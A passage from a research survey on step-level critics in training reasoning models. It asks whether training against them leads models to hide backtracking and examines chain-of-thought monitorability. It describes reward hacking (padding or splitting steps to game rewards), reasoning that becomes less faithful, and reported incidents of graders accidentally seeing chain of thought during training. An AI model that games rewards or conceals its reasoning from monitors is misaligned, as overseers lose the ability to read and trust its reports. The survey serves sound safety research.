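Reading such a score as a chance of success can make a program overconfident. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number of attempts needed to succeed at least once with probability C is

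N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p), rounded up

If a model solves a problem on 30% of its attempts, it needs 13 attempts for a 99% chance of at least one correct answer. *Know What You Don't Know* used the critic's score for the question alone as the estimate of this success rate and allowed up to 64 attempts. On MATH500, this led to an average of 1.04 attempts per problem, which means the critic had scored nearly every question at 0.99 or higher before seeing any reasoning. The smallest Llama model solved 22.8% of the problems this way, compared with 47.6% when it always made 64 attempts. With a recalibrated critic, it solved 46.2% using about 41 attempts per problem.

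To recalibrate the critic, the researchers trained it further on success rates from rollouts and had it predict a range instead of a single number. A program can then use the cautious end of the range. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* builds a similar idea into the critic from the start. For each prefix, the critic predicts a mean μ and a concentration κ, which is higher when the critic is more certain. The uncertainty in the score is

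σ = √(μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1))

A score of 0.8 has an uncertainty of 0.2 if κ is 3, but 0.05 if κ is 63. Choosing among 16 solutions with a rule that penalized uncertain steps improved accuracy by 1.3 to 3.4 points over a standard critic, depending on the underlying model. The penalty could help with a plausible wrong guess if the critic gives that guess high uncertainty. It doesn't affect the lucky guess, because a critic can correctly give 17 a high score with low uncertainty.

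### Confident wording

*EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026), the most direct test of how wording affects step critics, found a small effect. It added phrases such as "clearly" and "by definition" to solutions without changing their answers. The test used 4,687 solutions, many with deliberately inserted errors, and compared five critics' scores before and after the additions. The table shows how often a solution's score rose by more than a tenth of its original value and how much the correlation between scores and correctness fell.

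| Critic | Solutions with a higher score (%) | Fall in correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 6.5 | 0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 13.9 | 0.015 |
| RLHFlow | 2.8 | 0.002 |
| Skywork | 9.5 | 0.020 |
| DeepSeek | 8.1 | 0.010 |

Redundant steps did far more damage. They raised the Qwen critic's score for 47.6% of solutions and lowered Math-Shepherd's correlation by 0.128. Confident phrases lowered Math-Shepherd's average score very slightly and affected its correlation no more than neutral filler did (0.012). The confidence of the added words doesn't seem to have mattered, at least for that critic.

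Reward models that score whole chat responses rather than separate steps are much more sensitive to wording. They are trained on people's preferences between responses. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them by comparing "The answer is …" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is …". A reward model should rank direct right answers highest, followed by hedged right answers, hedged wrong answers and direct wrong answers.

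When the right answer was hedged, the models ranked it above a direct wrong answer less often, by an average of 22.6 percentage points (range 9.4 to 30.6). When both answers were wrong, the models usually preferred the direct one. On grade-school maths, one of the strongest models preferred the hedged wrong answer only 0.7% of the time. But on one set of general-knowledge questions, a model from the Allen Institute for AI preferred hedged wrong answers 62.6% of the time.

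Fein and colleagues easily removed most of this bias. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that separated hedged answers from direct ones, then subtracted it before the model calculated its score. The penalty for hedging a right answer fell to between −3.6 and 1.8 points, and average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that a reward model scored plain statements highest, at 4.03 on average, followed by statements with strengthening words at 0.82, and scored hedged statements lowest, at −1.86. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached high or low confidence ratings to identical responses and found that reward models consistently scored the versions with high ratings higher, even when people had rejected the response.

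This history makes the *EST-PRM* result less reassuring, because the experiment added emphasis, while the main bias in whole-answer models is against hedging. A more direct test for step critics would add "I'm not sure, but" to correct steps and see whether the scores fall. A bias against hedging would matter for detours, because writers often introduce them tentatively, as in "Maybe try t + 1 = 5."

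### What a useful check earns

Some training methods reward a step for making the model more confident, but only in the known right answer. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* does this without a learned critic. After each step k, a program calculates ℓₖ, the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to the correct answer. The step's progress reward is

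Δₖ = max(0, ℓₖ − the highest earlier ℓ)

The method also penalizes long solutions. If a solution has length L and the median correct solution to the same problem has length M, the total penalty for a solution longer than M is

P = λ · (L − M) / M

where λ sets its strength. The program divides P among the steps in proportion to exp(−gₖ/τ), where gₖ = ℓₖ − ℓₖ₋₁ is the step's own gain and τ controls how unevenly the penalty falls. Steps that gain little therefore pay the most.

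Suppose a model gives the correct answer, 17, a probability of 0.1 before it starts reasoning. In one solution it derives 17 and then confirms it. In another it finds the right root but writes 16, then notices that 16 is even and corrects the mistake. The probabilities below are invented. For simplicity, 17 is a single token, λ and τ are 1, and both solutions are 50% too long, so P = 0.5.

| Step | Probability of 17 afterwards | Progress reward | Penalty | Total |
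|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound solution: set up equation | 0.4 | 1.39 | −0.07 | 1.31 |
| Sound solution: derive 17 | 0.9 | 0.81 | −0.13 | 0.68 |
| Sound solution: confirm 17 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Repaired solution: set up equation | 0.4 | 1.39 | −0.02 | 1.36 |
| Repaired solution: find root | 0.9 | 0.81 | −0.04 | 0.77 |
| Repaired solution: slip to 16 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.42 | −0.42 |
| Repaired solution: check and repair | 0.9 | 0 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

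The confirming check receives no progress reward and the largest share of the penalty. The check that rescues the answer receives little of the penalty, but it also receives no progress reward, because it only restores a probability the model had already reached. If it had raised the probability to 0.95, it would have received only 0.05. The program then subtracts the average step reward in correct solutions, so even a step with a total of 0 usually gets a negative signal.

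By contrast, a bare guess of 17 at the start might raise the probability from 0.1 to 0.99 and earn 2.29 in one step, slightly more than the whole derivation earns. A wrong guess would earn nothing, because the method gives step rewards only in solutions that reach the correct answer.

A separate reward for the final answer preserves the incentive for useful checks. Without the repair, the second solution would have ended with 16 and lost that reward, which the formula weights more than three times as heavily as the step rewards. If checking corrects one solution in ten, it earns a large reward on that one and loses a little on each of the other nine. The method therefore discourages checking mainly where checking seldom changes the answer.

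The method made solutions shorter and slightly more accurate. Across five sets of maths problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote 64.3% less text, and its accuracy rose from 47.7% to 53.4%. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote 50.8% less, and its accuracy rose from 64.2% to 66.8%. But with the step rewards alone, the smaller model's accuracy fell to 45.4%, and giving them more than about 0.4 times the weight of the outcome reward sharply reduced accuracy on the AIME. Each step was about 350 tokens long, so a one-line check would usually have shared its reward with the text around it.

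### The case for judging early

Settling early can help if a critic can tell which openings are good. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, split reasoning at the word "Alternatively", which often marks a change of approach. They made the model answer using only the text before that word. When this early answer was wrong, final accuracy was 40% lower on average. The drop appeared on both easier and harder problems.

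That is a correlation, but a second experiment tested the effect directly. The researchers took the model's own correct conclusion, removed the sentences that stated the answer, and used the rest as the opening of a new attempt. In another version, they also changed the remaining mentions of the answer by 1 or 10. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model reached the right answer 94.8% of the time from the correct opening but 28.5% from the altered one. For Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell from 71.4% to 37.0%. An early commitment to a wrong number can be very hard to undo, although these openings were polished conclusions and more persuasive than an ordinary first step. Recovery was much more common in the tests by von Recum and colleagues, where models faced problems they could already solve.

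Liao and colleagues then used the Qwen critic to filter openings. A model wrote 64 openings of 512 tokens each, the critic kept the 16 it scored highest, and the model finished only those. A majority vote among the finished solutions decided the answer. The table compares the results with those from finishing all 64, averaged over four sets of maths and science problems.

| Model | Accuracy with 64 (%) | Accuracy with the best 16 (%) | Share of tokens used (%) |
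|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5B | 41.2 | 41.5 | 28 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B | 70.2 | 70.1 | 29 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.8 | 68.9 | 28 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B | 57.6 | 57.9 | 29 |

The filter cut token use by about 70% without reducing accuracy. Much of the saving comes from finishing fewer solutions, so the critic deserves credit only for any improvement over 16 unfiltered solutions. A critic ten times larger and a reward model for whole answers worked about equally well, which suggests the choice of critic mattered little. Openings of 256 tokens gave worse results, probably because they contained too little reasoning to judge. A filter like this could still discard a slow start that would have led to a useful solution, but keeping 16 openings makes that mistake less harmful than keeping one.

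### Answers that settle before the text

A model's internal activity can also reveal an early decision that its text doesn't show. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's activity, to predict whether a solution would be correct. A predictive signal appeared within the first few reasoning tokens, even after the researchers balanced problem difficulty.

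On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used probes to read the answer from a model's activity well before the text committed to it. Forcing the model to answer early often produced the same choice it would have made at the end. An early answer isn't necessarily premature, because the model may already know the answer to a factual question, and the reasoning that follows may be unnecessary.

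Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, tested whether such early signals affect what a model does. A probe could sometimes predict whether the model would call an external tool before it had written any reasoning tokens. When the researchers altered the model's activity along the direction the probe had found, the decision flipped in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and test. In its written reasoning, the model often justified the new decision instead of arguing against it.

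A step critic that reads only text has little chance of detecting premature confidence. If a model settles on 17 at once and then writes a sound derivation, the critic receives the same seven lines it would receive from a model that worked the answer out, so it must give them the same scores.

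## Whether critics invite models to hide their backtracking

A critic that reads only text also can't tell whether a model backtracked on its way to a clean derivation. If a critic scores the 17 solution higher without lines 3 to 5, which contain the failed trials of 3 and t = 4, training will make such clean texts more common.

### One score, three explanations

If training against a critic makes visible backtracking disappear from a model's solutions, the model may be exploring less, either because it now commits to its first idea or because its first ideas have improved. It may be exploring as much as before but writing less of it down, so that it still tries 3 and 4 internally before writing 17. Or it may be exploring in text that the critic doesn't receive. For example, if a developer gives the critic only a reasoning model's final response, the model can still use trial and error in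 its thinking text.

A model that explores less will be less accurate if the detours were useful. If it still explores but doesn't write the exploration down, it can stay as accurate, but it misleads people who read the chain of thought as a record of how it reached its answer. If it writes the exploration somewhere else, this may do no harm, as long as people can still read it.

The critic's score rises in every case, and a more accurate critic wouldn't help distinguish the explanations. That requires measuring something other than the text the critic reads.

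### Measurements that could separate them

The table gives the result that each explanation predicts in the simplest case.

| Measurement | Explores less | Explores without writing it | Explores in other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's score | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Backtracking in the text the critic reads | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Backtracking in everything the model writes | Falls | Falls | Unchanged |
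| Changes of answer in the model's internal activity | Fall | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Inserted mistakes repaired without comment | No more than before | More than before | More, but only in the text the critic reads |

Researchers often measure written backtracking by counting words such as "wait". This is easy but unreliable, because a model can write "wait" and then continue exactly as before. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026), which traces where that word comes from, cites findings that models already use reflective wording before any reinforcement learning and that such wording doesn't by itself raise accuracy.

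OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) comes closer to testing for hidden backtracking. It defines monitorability as the ability of a monitor, usually another language model, to predict properties of a model's behaviour. Some of its 13 evaluations use problems with only a few valid solution paths, which experts list, and test whether a monitor can tell which steps the model took. These evaluations cover the steps a successful solution requires, but a full test would also have to cover the paths a model tried and dropped, which are much harder to establish.

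Inserting mistakes avoids part of that difficulty, because the researchers know where each mistake is. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) put errors into chains of thought and sorted the recoveries by hand. It called a recovery faithful if the model identified the error in writing, and unfaithful if it did not. Running the same test before and after training against a critic would show whether unfaithful recoveries had become more common.

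Internal activity offers the most direct evidence, though it is the hardest to interpret. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* counted a change of answer only if one option led for at least three consecutive steps and the eventual final answer, a different option, later led for at least three. That definition filters out brief changes in the leading option. It suits models that reason without text on multiple-choice questions, but would need adapting for models that write their reasoning. *Answer Probing-Guided Search for Diverse Solution Exploration of LLMs* (2026) found that internal activity separated different solution paths more clearly than the meaning of the text did, so activity might also show how many paths a model considered.

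But finding an answer in a model's activity doesn't prove that the model searched for it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes experiments that copied activity from one run into another. Activity from a chain that ended in a wrong answer sometimes produced the right one. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) also acknowledges that early signals in a model's activity don't identify one place where the reasoning happens.

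Any such study also needs a comparison run without the critic. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) and *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) found that reasoning can become less informative even when training puts no pressure on it.

### The argument for concealment

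The worry that critics encourage hidden backtracking rests on four premises:

1. The critic gives lower scores to text with visible detours.
2. Training changes the model in response to those scores.
3. The model can succeed without showing the detour.
4. Hiding a detour is easier to learn than not needing it.

Some critics do lower the score for backtracking, as Yang and colleagues found for corrected mistakes, but not all critics do. *R2-Write* (2026), which trains models for open-ended writing, adds a reward for good reflection and revision. The researchers graded each revision on whether it identified a real problem, proposed a suitable change and led to that change in the final text. The added reward improved these grades and made the thinking text 20% shorter than ordinary reinforcement learning did. Under a reward like this, a model loses credit if it leaves a useful revision out of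 the text. Jia and colleagues sketched a design that scores only the claims a writer still stands by, which would also remove the reason to hide a corrected mistake.

A model trained against a critic can raise its score in many ways besides hiding its backtracking. Policies in *ScalePRM* (2025) wrote more and more steps as their reward rose, and other policies trained against critics ended up writing almost nothing. If padding or writing very little already earns a high score, training puts little pressure on the model to hide its backtracking.

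An outcome reward also protects useful detours, as long as the critic's penalty is smaller than the detour's expected gain. If a right answer earns 1 and a detour raises the chance of a right answer from 0.6 to 0.7, the detour adds 0.1 to the expected reward, which outweighs a deduction of 0.05 for a visible detour.

| What the model does | Chance of success | Deduction | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
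| Writes the detour | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Skips the detour | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Explores just as well without writing | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |

Training would favour the visible detour over no detour. It would favour unwritten exploration over both only if that exploration keeps more than half of the detour's benefit, since 0.60 plus half of 0.10 is 0.65. The argument therefore depends heavily on how well a model can explore without writing.

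Models can do a little of their search without writing it out. In the CountDown experiments by Qin and colleagues, a small model improved when the researchers left the last step of each search out of its training records. A game with four numbers has 1,152 paths. By the last step, two numbers remain and the model only has to choose among four operations, so the text still had to cover the 288 combinations that lead up to it.

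Language models sometimes recover silently from mistakes that researchers insert, but spontaneous cases seem rare. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for solutions in which a model made an error and later corrected it without saying so. It found them only where the model had probably seen the problem during training. The models tested were from around 2024, and the search could have missed exploration that never produced a written error. Still, silently trying two square roots is a much smaller task than silently searching a Sudoku grid with about 60 empty cells.

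It is also unclear whether models learn to hide their backtracking more easily than they learn to reason better. Kang and colleagues found that rechecking an answer seldom changes it, so a model may often lose little by dropping this step. But the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites evidence that harder problems, which have more possibilities to search, require more backtracking in the training data. The problems where models most need to backtrack are therefore probably also the hardest to search silently. Concealment seems most likely on moderately difficult problems, where backtracking still helps but is short enough to leave unwritten.

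OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* provides some evidence that hiding backtracking is difficult. The researchers gave 13 models problems to solve and an instruction about their reasoning, such as to write it only in lowercase. The frontier models followed the instruction between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Their reasoning often acknowledged the failure and then repeated it. Compliance was lower when the reasoning was longer, and it fell more than tenfold in one 7-billion-parameter model during reinforcement learning.

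However, training with a reward can make some kinds of text rarer even if the model can't deliberately control its reasoning when instructed to. OpenAI itself warns that direct pressure on reasoning could still make it harder to monitor. The tests also predate OpenAI's GPT-6 models.

### The nearest experiments

No published experiment seems to have directly tested whether training against a step critic reduces written backtracking while exploration continues. The closest experiment is in *Linking Process to Outcome*, which counted expressions such as "rethink" and "let's check" per 1,000 tokens while a 7-billion-parameter policy trained against different critics.

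With the paper's own critic, reflective wording rose steadily, along with accuracy on MATH500. This is surprising, because that critic never rewards a repair. The reward for step t is

rₜ = log(1 − h(t))

where h(t) is the estimated chance of a first error at that step. A step with h = 0.5 costs 0.69, but a safe check with h = 0.01 costs only 0.01. The policy may have learned to write cheap checks without learning to recover from mistakes, and a word count can't separate the two.

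Reflective wording grew little or not at all in policies trained with a conventional critic or with one trained to rank steps. Those policies also became extremely repetitive, and their accuracy collapsed. Repetition distorts the count of reflective words per 1,000 tokens, so this result isn't good evidence that the critics suppressed backtracking. None of these runs measured exploration that the policies didn't write out.

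Yu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Unnecessary Reflection*, penalized reflective words directly, using a word counter instead of a learned critic. Their reward for a correct solution is

r = 1 − α₁ · f(reflective words) − α₂ · f(length)

and an incorrect solution earns 0. The function f rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as a solution exceeds the average for correct solutions to the same problem. The two weights always add up to 0.2. The weight on reflective words is 0.05 for solutions with up to 40 of them, 0.10 for up to 80 and 0.15 beyond that.

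Suppose correct solutions to a problem contain 60 reflective words on average, with a standard deviation of 30. A correct solution of average length gets a reward of about 0.87 if it has 90 such words and 0.91 if it has 30. The reward is the same whether the model reconsidered less or only used fewer of the listed words.

Accuracy still rose across five sets of maths problems, by 5.8 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that wrote 53% less and by 2.7 points for a 7-billion-parameter model that wrote 35% less. With a length penalty alone, the smaller model gained only 1.4 points, so discouraging reflective words seems to have helped in itself. Yu and colleagues measured words, length and accuracy but not exploration, so the models may have stopped repeating unproductive reasoning, or they may have kept checking their work without using reflective words.

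Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, did look beyond the text. They trained three models with pressure to write shorter reasoning, giving 15 combinations of model and method. They then tested whether reading the reasoning helped another model predict the trained model's answers to similar questions. If a is the accuracy of those predictions, their measure is

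gain = (a with reasoning − a without reasoning) / (1 − a without reasoning)

If predictions are right 60% of the time without the reasoning and 72% with it, the gain is 0.12/0.40, or 30%. Training lowered the gain significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations.

Most of the loss came from models answering less consistently, which no explanation could make up for. Before training, one model predicted diabetes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and for almost nobody else. After training, it still named glucose as the main risk factor in its reasoning, but its answers no longer followed glucose reliably, and the gain on this task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%. A chain of thought can therefore become a worse guide to a model's behaviour without the model concealing anything.

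In a separate test, Lewis-Lim and colleagues added a misleading hint to medical questions and checked whether a monitor could detect its influence from the reasoning. On a detection score from 0 to 1, most of the trained models lost 0.1 or less, but all three trained under the tightest length limit lost more than 0.2. In one of these three, the share of responses that adopted the hinted answer while seeming to ignore the hint rose from 6% before training to 40% afterwards. This is the nearest measured case of an influence that persists while the text stops showing it. However, the training pressure was on length, and following a hint differs from searching for a solution.

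Earlier studies of length penalties disagreed. According to Lewis-Lim and colleagues, MacDermott and colleagues (2025) found no consistent effect on monitorability, while Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) predicted that it would fall and confirmed this on toy tasks.

### Selection changes the text, training changes the model

The effect is different when a critic only selects among solutions. Suppose 40% of a model's solutions contain a visible detour, and a critic picks one of every eight, choosing one without a detour whenever it can. All eight would contain a detour only 0.07% of the time, so users would almost never see one. The model would still write detours in 40% of its attempts, and anyone with access to the rejected attempts could read them.

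*How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) treats this kind of parallel sampling as implicit backtracking, because the program tries several paths and drops the bad ones. The final text omits the dropped paths, but the program's records can include them. Guided decoding works similarly.

*Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"!* (2025) goes further and suppresses reflective words while a model is writing. This can change the course of a solution but doesn't change the model, which uses those words again once the suppression ends. If developers later train a model on the solutions a critic selected, however, the critic's choices influence the model itself, and it may learn to write only the kind of text the critic favored.

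### When graders saw the reasoning by accident

Evidence about pressure on reasoning in large commercial models comes mostly from cases where developers applied it by mistake. OpenAI has a policy against grading the chain of thought while it trains reasoning models. One reason is that its own researchers, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025) that strong pressure against bad reasoning can make the reasoning look better without ending the bad behaviour.

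In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a new automated system had found breaches of this policy. Graders had seen the reasoning in some training runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking, for the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and for two smaller models. GPT-5.5 was not affected. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, but said it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, saw an early draft of OpenAI's report. Its *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI. Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected stages. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, but not GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found that Instant's monitorability score was unaffected. The reviewer judged that this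 evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the disclosure would otherwise have caused.

The remaining concern is weak pressure in a very large training run. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. Redwood Research imagines a model that mentions a misaligned goal in 0.1% of those attempts and gets a lower reward only in those cases. That would be 0.015 × 0.001, or 15 attempts in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake.) The model might learn to stop mentioning such goals while its monitorability score stayed the same. The reviewer put the chance that training had suppressed signs of misalignment in this way at perhaps 3%.

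Even a small fraction of a huge run can be a lot of training. Redwood Research guesses the run might have involved ten trillion tokens. If the reasoning swayed the grader in 1% of the affected attempts, 1.5 billion tokens would still have been under pressure. Most published experiments on how quickly training damages monitorability are probably small by comparison.

OpenAI partly answered this with experiments that put pressure on reasoning in more samples than all but one of the released models had experienced. The pressure wasn't enough to change the properties the researchers examined, such as how confident the reasoning was. The reviewer found this compelling for those properties, but pointed out that others could change faster. Nobody has reported how quickly backtracking changes.

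The reassuring result with these graders is hard to apply to step critics. The graders judged each attempt as a whole, and the reasoning was only part of what they could read. A step critic scores the reasoning itself, one step at a time, usually in every training attempt. But a critic that checks algebra puts little direct pressure on what a model writes about its goals.

Anthropic has had similar accidents. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier, separate error exposed less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, near the end of training. Opus 4's reasoning was also exposed, apparently because the company hadn't decided whether to avoid this.

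Reading a random sample of what the graders received would probably have caught the larger error. It affected 8% of episodes, so a sample of 100 would have a 99.98% chance of including at least one affected episode. For an error affecting 0.01% of episodes, the chance is about 1%. Redwood Research also suggests an automatic test that changes only the reasoning in a sample of attempts and checks whether the reward changes. This test would flag any step critic that scores the chain of thought, because such a critic is meant to respond to the reasoning.

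The same article argues that such training mainly affects whether a model writes down thoughts it doesn't need. It probably does less to help a model think silently about problems that require written work. For backtracking, this suggests that a critic could remove the quick trial of 3 from the 17 solution long before it taught a model to do a difficult search silently.

### What the developers' policies leave open

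OpenAI's policy rules out rewarding the steps of a chain of thought, which is the most obvious use of a step critic in reinforcement learning. Selecting among finished attempts is compatible with the policy, since selection alone doesn't train the model. OpenAI also said it would report how well its models can control their reasoning, alongside monitorability, in the system cards for new frontier models, beginning with GPT-5.4 Thinking.

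Anthropic's position was less settled when Redwood Research wrote that preserving readable reasoning was not a top priority for the company and that its risk report didn't rely much on readable reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk published by FAR.AI, welcomes the discussion of monitorability in system cards from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and calls on developers to use measurements of monitorability in decisions about training and release.

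Developers who want step rewards could have the critic grade only the final response, leaving the trial and error in the thinking text ungraded but readable. This safeguard is incomplete because training on outputs can also change the reasoning that precedes them. Redwood Research considers it very plausible that this spillover, or training on text from earlier models, affects monitorability more than the small amount of accidental grading did.

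## When an imperfect critic still helps

Training against a step critic carries all of these risks, so it is worth doing only if the critic adds something that checking the final answer doesn't. The most obvious thing it could add is feedback on failed attempts. When training compares several attempts at a problem and all of them fail, an outcome reward provides no learning signal, even if some attempts began well.

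### The case against step rewards

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried step critics while training its R1 reasoning model but abandoned them for three reasons, which it described in its 2025 report on R1. First, a single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, the correctness of a step is hard to judge, because automatic labels were not good enough and human labels don't scale. Third, a learned critic encourages reward hacking, where the policy learns to score well without reasoning well, and retraining the critic takes more compute and complicates the process. DeepSeek still considered such critics useful for reranking finished answers and guiding search, but not worth the extra compute in large-scale reinforcement learning. The report includes no figures for these attempts.

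Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, report a similar result with much smaller models. In one of their tasks, the model must work out one price from a list of price comparisons between restaurant dishes. They removed a necessary comparison from half of the problems, so the right answer to those is "Unknown". They tried several ways of splitting the reasoning into steps and several sources of step rewards, including a language model judge, rules that matched intermediate prices, and heuristics based on the model's uncertainty, but none gave a useful training signal.

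This should have been a good case for step rewards. Before training, the three models solved fewer than 10% of the price problems. Because their derivations almost never succeeded, all three learned from an outcome reward alone to answer "Unknown" every time, which is right half the time. Adding one correct worked solution to each group of attempts helped instead, and took a 1.7-billion-parameter model to 99.3% accuracy. For a 3-billion-parameter model, that method reached only 65.7%, while training on easier problems first reached 94.1%.

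The step-reward failures appear in an appendix without figures, and none of the rewards came from a critic trained for the purpose, so the failures are weak evidence against good critics. But they suggest that worked solutions or easier problems can be a better remedy when a policy almost always fails.

### Rewarding the steps before the first error

*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the critic much more narrowly. Its method, Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO), applies the critic only to solutions with wrong answers, and only to find the first error. The policy numbers its steps, and VPPO treats the first step that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scores below 0.8 as the error. All the text of a correct solution gets a reward of 1. In a wrong solution, the text before the first error gets 0.5 and the rest gets 0. The program then subtracts the average for the group of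 attempts.

Suppose there are four attempts, and the rewarded opening makes up 40% of each wrong one. A wrong solution then averages 0.2, and the training signals are:

| Right attempts | Right solution | Opening of a wrong solution | Rest of a wrong solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | – | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| 1 of 4 | +0.6 | +0.1 | −0.4 |
| 2 of 4 | +0.4 | −0.1 | −0.6 |

With only an outcome reward, the first row would be all zeros. In the second row, each wrong solution would get −0.25 throughout, including its correct opening. Good openings can still get a negative signal when many attempts succeed, as in the last row. Liu and colleagues raised such negative values to 0 for the most capable model they trained.

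Failed attempts often seem to begin with steps worth saving. In 88% of 3,000 failed attempts, the critic marked at least one step as correct before the first error, and these openings made up 34% of the steps on average. In another test, a model failed 8 of 30 AIME problems in all 32 attempts, but solved each of the 8 at least once when it continued from the good openings of those attempts. This comparison favors the openings, however, because each one got 32 continuations, so a problem could get up to 1,024 extra tries.

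The gains in training were small. The table shows average accuracy across eight sets of maths problems. The outcome-only runs use the same averaging as VPPO, which makes them a fairer baseline than the one in the paper's main results.

| Policy | Outcome only (%) | Average step score mixed in (%) | VPPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 37.0 | 35.2 | 38.0 |
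| Qwen3-4B, thinking off | 43.3 | 39.8 | 44.8 |

VPPO raised scores by 1.0 to 1.5 points, and about three-quarters of the 8-billion-parameter model's gain came from a single competition. The improvement was larger when the models had many attempts. With 128 attempts per AIME problem, the 8-billion-parameter model solved 59.9% of the problems at least once after VPPO training, compared with 53.3% after outcome-only training. This fits the idea that VPPO preserves approaches that an outcome reward would discourage.

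The middle column matters more for the general question because it shows a critic making training worse. The reward formula comes from Zou and colleagues, who had found that it helped. It takes 80% of the reward from the average step score and 20% from the answer. A fluent wrong solution whose steps average 0.9 therefore gets a reward of 0.72, while a right solution whose steps average 0.6 gets 0.68. In VPPO, a wrong solution always gets a lower reward than a right one.

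Even this narrow reward had a loophole. A policy could split a long step containing an error into many short ones, so that more of its text came before the error. One model spread a short algebra problem over 26 steps. The fix was to end the reward before the error, by as many tokens as the question contained. With this change, the same policy solved the problem in four steps, and average accuracy for Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 34.4% to 35.4%. Accuracy was almost the same with a bonus of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 for the good opening, but at 0.9 it fell to 33.0%, below the outcome-only result.

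### What VPPO does to a corrected mistake

VPPO does not use the critic when the final answer is right. A solution that mistakenly gives 16, corrects it because 16 is even, and answers 17 gets the full reward for every line, so a critic that scores corrections too low can do no harm in this case.

If the writer instead repairs the slip but then miscopies the answer as 71, the opening before the slip gets the bonus, while the slip, the repair and the miscopied answer all get 0. An outcome reward wouldn't distinguish these three either, but VPPO penalizes them more (−0.4 instead of −0.25 in the example with one right attempt). A critic trained to recognize repairs wouldn't help, because VPPO doesn't use the critic's judgments of steps after the first error.

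Liu and colleagues tested the critic on 1,700 solutions with wrong answers. With a cut-off of 0.8, it located the first error exactly in 63.2% of them, placed it too early in 25.0% and too late in 7.3%, and found no error in the remaining 4.5%. A cut-off of 0.5 was almost as accurate but placed the error too late twice as often. They chose 0.8 because flagging an error late rewards wrong steps, while flagging it early only withholds a bonus from correct ones.

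I don't think early flags are harmless, though, because the correct steps after the flag also get the stronger negative signal. If the critic tends to flag tentative steps such as "Try t + 1 = 3", useful detours in failed attempts will get that signal too. When the critic accepts such a step, VPPO gives it a more favorable signal than an outcome reward does.

VPPO does little about premature confidence. It rewards a lucky guess of 17 as fully as a derivation, because the answer is right. A wrong guess in the first line gets no reward if the critic catches it. The critic gives the policy no incentive to hide backtracking in successful solutions, but in failed ones the policy benefits from making its first visible error later. The experiments didn't measure whether the policy learned to do this by omitting parts of its reasoning.

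### Comparing wrong solutions with each other

Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, keep the critic's scores but stop them from rewarding wrong solutions as a group. Their method, PROGRS, uses the recalibrated Qwen critic from *Know What You Don't Know*, which predicts the chance of success. If S is a solution's overall score from the critic, the training signal is

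outcome signal + λ · S, for a right solution

outcome signal + λ · (S − average S of the wrong solutions), for a wrong one

where λ sets the critic's weight. The bonuses for the wrong solutions to a problem therefore add up to 0.

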